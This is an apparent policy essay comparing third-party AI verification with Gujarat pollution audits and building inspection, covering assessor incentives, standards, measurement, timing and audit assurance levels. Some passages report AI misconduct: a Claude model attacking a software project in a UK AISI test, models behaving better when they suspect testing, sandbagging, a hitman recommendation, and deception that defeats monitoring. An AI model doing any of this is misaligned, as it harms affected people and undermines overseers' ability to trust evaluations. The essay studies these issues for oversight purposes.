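The best test of what happens when someone other than the inspected business picks and pays the inspector comes from factories rather than buildings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, that covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

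The existing system had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

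About half the plants, chosen at random, got a different arrangement:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these repeat measurements earned more.

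The researchers also repeated measurements at ordinary plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of readings were over the legal limit, but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

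Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. This was not merely because better auditors joined the scheme, since auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where they were assigned and paid centrally. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the other plants, and the dirtiest had cut their pollution the most. Plants had reason to take an honest report seriously, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

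Some false reporting continued. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeat checks would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Turkey adopted assignment and a set fee, but apparently not pay for accuracy.

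Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other sectors. A second engineer can check an emission reading a week later, but a footing is much harder to reinspect once a builder has poured concrete over it.

### Should AI developers choose their assessors?

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, applies this worry to independent verification organizations. Under the main proposals, the developer selects and pays the organisation that judges it. A verifier known to be strict could lose customers to a more lenient one, even if both hold government licences. The FRONTIER Act's rules on independence from the AI industry would not remove the incentive to be lenient.

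The same issue arises in the states. The more a certificate helps a developer in court, the more the developer gains by finding whoever grants it most easily. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. *Liability for misuse of models* describes a similar proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, to protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they opt in to a licensed private body's standards.

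As a remedy, LawAI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would pay for its mistake, whereas the FRONTIER Act would protect an IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. In another essay, LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, a benefit the homeowner has little reason to pay for. A company that insures the whole street has more reason to pay for it, because it covers the claims on every house.

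But insurers can only price risks sensibly if they understand them. LawAI itself acknowledges elsewhere that early cyber insurers struggled because most companies kept attacks secret and attackers kept changing their methods. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. Insurers also have less reason to worry about catastrophes that would bankrupt them, because they cannot pay out more than they have.

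Supporters of competing verifiers can reasonably reply that someone has to examine the models, whoever bears the loss. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists insurance cover among the possible rewards for developers that submit to verification, so an insurer could use an IVO's findings. Fathom also expects competition to improve the tests. Current evaluations often try a handful of prompts, but some failures appear only after hundreds of conversational turns. A verifier with a better method could win business.

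Supporters respond to the conflict of interest by pointing to the government's role. Fathom stresses that its model separates the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard. A developer can choose its tester but not the safety outcome it must meet, and a verifier that sells easy passes can lose its licence. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom compares verification to an independent crash test rather than an audit of whether a company kept its promises. The distinction matters because an assessor who reads a developer's test results without repeating the tests can be misled, as the British Board of Agrément was in the Grenfell case.

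The reply works only if the government can tell when a verifier is being lenient. In Gujarat, too, the government set the pollution limits and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certification, yet auditors passed plants that were over the limit. Reporting improved when plants could no longer choose their auditors or set their pay, and someone rechecked the readings.

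## Where does the comparison break down for general-purpose AI?

The reformed pollution audits in Gujarat relied on a fixed limit and on instruments that gave everyone the same reading. Building inspectors have similar advantages because their code changes only every few years and engineers have tested most of the materials for generations. Auditors of general-purpose AI have neither a stable standard nor consistent measurements. They also deal with a product that has no fixed use, can do harm before its release, and belongs to a company that holds most of the evidence.

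### Pace

At the end of 2025, the 2024 building code's cycle still had months left. OpenAI had by then released at least eight flagship models since the code went to print: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

A standard written for one general-purpose AI model may not suit the next. In less than a year, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's underlying model, let users submit images and added an image generator. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that these changes would have made an audit standard for the original product useless by the end of 2023.

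In Europe, the standards weren't ready in time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts special duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. It presumes that a company complies if it follows official European standards. The European Commission asked two standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one that August. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

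Late standards explain part of this delay. Lawmakers also cited late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Politics probably mattered too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) notes the talk of "simplification" and competitiveness around the amendment. She considers the duties excessive and thinks the EU has only postponed the problem.

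The speed of AI isn't clearly to blame either. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average and that the Commission wants to cut that to four. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start only once it had confirmed that standards were available, but *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates. The duties could therefore begin before the standards exist. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

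Some critics think building codes already change too fast. Erickson (2026), in *Building Code Reform Needs Longer Cycles and More Scrutiny*, draws on several hundred hours of code reviews in Minnesota to argue for longer revision cycles and for evaluating new requirements in the field before they spread. That approach is workable for buildings because a staircase built in 2032 will work much like one built today. But if an AI regulator spent six years studying a rule, hardly anyone would still be using the models in the study by the time it ended.

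Manheim and colleagues would set up a permanent board to keep audit methods current, like the bodies that maintain accounting standards. The FRONTIER Act would also push each verifier to keep its methods current, because an IVO would lose its licence if new technology made them obsolete. But the International Code Council is a permanent body too, and it needs three years to revise its codes, partly because of its hearings and votes. A board that revised its methods every few months would have to drop some of those steps, which also limit industry's influence.

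### Measurement

Structural rules are based on loads that engineers can estimate, such as snow, wind and the weight of a crowd, and on tests that another laboratory can repeat. If a beam fails at a certain load in the laboratory, an identical beam will fail at about the same load in a building. Companies can still cheat, but to pass its fire test before the Grenfell fire, Celotex had to physically change the test wall by putting different materials into it.

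AI safety tests have no comparable link to outcomes. A tester might ask a model a few hundred questions about making a biological weapon and score the answers, but nobody knows how to convert that score into the chance that someone will kill 50 people with the model's help.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, attributes the difficulty to training, which leaves a model with rules that no programmer wrote and no one can yet read. In ordinary software, by contrast, programmers can usually trace a failure to a line of code. She cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also advised a user who was unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

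Unlike a beam, a model can also recognise when it is being tested. In July 2026, a Claude model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published that October, reports that newer Claude models attacked less often when the scenario was replayed, but said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone doesn't show whether the newer models are safer or only behave better when they think someone is checking.

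AI rules tend towards performance requirements because no one can yet write prescriptive ones for the inside of a frontier model. A building code can prescribe stud spacing because engineers have already worked out which spacings are safe. AI legislators instead state the result they want and leave developers and assessors to work out whether a model achieves it. Landwehr would have kept such requirements out of his proposed building code for software because he considered them too hard to check.

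New Zealand tried this approach with buildings in the 1990s. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced prescriptive local bylaws with a national performance-based code. Outside walls, for example, had to keep out water that could damage the building. A builder could follow an officially accepted design, or persuade either the council or a competing private certifier that another design would work.

Many builders chose a Mediterranean look, with little or no roof overhang and a smooth cladding fixed straight to the frame. Water that got in through cracks and badly sealed windows had no way to drain. From 1998 the rules also allowed untreated pine in the frames, which rotted quickly once wet. In 2002 a government-commissioned review led by Don Hunn found failures throughout the building system. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a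 cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

New Zealand's requirement that walls keep water out was sensible, but the people who approved the walls had too little evidence that they would meet it, and the leaks took years to show. Later rules brought back treated timber, called for a drained gap behind the cladding on riskier walls, and required the bodies approving plans to be accredited. This was partly a return to prescriptive rules, which was possible because builders already knew how to make a dry wall. AI developers have no equally well-understood design to go back to. An official judging a new AI safety method also has no accepted method to compare it with, as officials did when they assessed tall timber buildings.

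Manheim and colleagues suggest auditing how developers make a model as well as the model itself. Some flaws, such as deliberately corrupted training data, may leave no visible trace in the finished product. They also suggest that developers predict a model's abilities before training, so that evaluators can compare the predictions with the results. A large error in either direction would show that the developer understands its system less well than it thought, but a model could match every prediction and still be dangerous.

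### Generality

A building code classifies buildings by their use. Schools and warehouses need different exits, and an owner who converts one into the other must meet the requirements for the new use. The user of a general-purpose model can switch from getting help with homework to getting help with hacking by typing another sentence, without seeking approval.

One response is to regulate the uses anyway, as the EU's high-risk duties do. A hiring tool and a medical device then each get rules that suit them. But these rules miss dangers that fall outside any approved use, such as help with weapons or a model that escapes during a test. Hadfield points out that governments regulate electricity directly, not only the appliances that run on it. Rules for uses can also be costly for the many businesses that adopt AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI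 Governance* that these costs would also affect developers by discouraging customers.

Rules for models put the burden on the few companies that make them, but legislators then have to define which models are covered. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. OpenAI then released o1, which gets better answers by using more computing power on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

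Even counting the operations used to train a model is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the operations used to generate artificial training data, or those in a failed run that the developer had to restart. A model that kept learning while customers used it would have no obvious end to its training.

One proposal would regulate AI developers rather than individual models. The rules would apply to any company that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, an estimated five to ten American firms. A company's duties could then extend beyond the properties of any model to matters such as protecting trade secrets or watching for sabotage by staff. Banks and insurers already work under rules of this kind because their products change quickly.

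Regulating developers according to their spending handles the generality problem better than the alternatives, but it also relies on a proxy. A small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would escape a spending threshold, much as o1-mini would have escaped a computing threshold. The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act combine the approaches by using training compute to define a frontier model and the company's finances to decide who must be audited. Neither replaces rules for particular uses. A hospital still needs to know whether a model reads scans accurately, and it can't learn that from an examination of the developer as a company.

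### Timing

An unfinished building can injure the people working on it, but a certificate of occupancy issued at the end still protects future residents because they normally haven't moved in yet. A model can do harm well before a final check. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved models under test, as did the attack in the UK institute's exercise.

Developers also use new models internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An inspection just before public release would come too late for all of these cases.

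Building inspection offers a partial model for catching AI risks before release, because inspectors check work during construction. A regulator could similarly require checks before a developer gives a model internet access in tests or lets its own staff use it, and the FRONTIER Act's assessments would cover internal models. Deciding when to inspect would be harder, though. A contractor calls the inspector at a recognised stage, whereas a developer may save many versions of a model during training and begin using any of them.

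An AI model's risks can also change after release. In early 2023, AutoGPT and similar programs linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed that models that only produced text couldn't do this, and Manheim and colleagues write that no internal audit had tested for it. The danger can grow even if the model stays the same. A model that poses no biological threat today might pose one once better tools for designing organisms become available.

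Existing buildings are largely exempt from new rules, but Hadfield suggests something closer to a permission that the government can suspend for AI models. In 2023, she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models before offering them in a country, and that business customers check the registration before buying. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not looked for, the government could suspend registrations and quickly halt sales. Customers would need a technical way to keep checking the registration, perhaps every time they used the model. Registration would do little about a model that its developer used only in-house, unless the law covered that use too.

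### Scale and access

Thousands of builders put up houses that are similar enough to compare, so researchers can study what works by comparing losses between groups of houses after a hurricane, as they did in Florida. There are too few AI developers for a similar study. A flaw in an AI model can also reach customers across the world at once, because each developer gives them copies of the same model, while a badly built house harms mainly the people in and around it.

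The developers also control the evidence about their models. An outsider can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it using public science. Hadfield observes that researchers can't do this with the largest AI models or reproduce their training, so governments get most of their knowledge from what the companies choose to disclose.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn when a company grants access, and who decides what the public then hears. Over 11 weeks, METR's small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". The access included figures on training, computing power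 and the test scores of unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Readers can't easily judge which figure to trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered.

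Anthropic also influenced what METR examined, whereas a contractor who told a building inspector to skip the footings would not get approval to pour the concrete. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. It also reports that METR took no payment but acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

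METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was still valuable. The evaluators agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but they said publicly that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The small number of developers is also an advantage. No city could station a permanent inspector at every building site, but a government could afford a resident team at each of ten AI companies if the law gave it a right to enter.

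### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what deeper access would involve. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit justifies. The auditor mostly takes the company's word at the lowest level, and assumes at the highest that the company may be trying to deceive it. The proposal comes from people with a stake in the field. Brundage heads AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, and three co-authors work at METR.

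| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Weeks to a few months; tests through an interface, some documents and interviews | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| **AAL-2** | Months; internal records, more interviews, and repeats of some of the company's own tests | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
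| **AAL-3** | Several years; full access to models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels unworkable, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon. METR's work at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length and much of its access. But an AAL-2 auditor would also see records of how the company allocates computing power, and Anthropic reportedly excluded similar information.

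Secrecy is an obstacle to audits at every level. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team read sensitive material on company premises, or having an AI system summarise it. Another option is a sealed computing environment where the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

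The proposal also replaces the annual report with continuing assessment. Because an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as management, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between. A building official similarly reviews a building when its owner applies to alter it, but an AI auditor would not have to wait for an application.

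These ideas help most with timing and access. Audits would cover internal use as well as released products, and auditors at the higher levels could look wherever they chose. Audit findings that expire would help oversight keep pace with AI development, although someone would still have to update the standards behind them. Auditors would also examine the whole company, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, so they would not have to predict every use of one model.

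Measurement improves the least. At AAL-2, auditors would look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately underperforming in tests and confirm that the model they had tested was the one customers were using. But even at AAL-4, an auditor could establish that a developer had honestly run every test it promised and still not know how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe.
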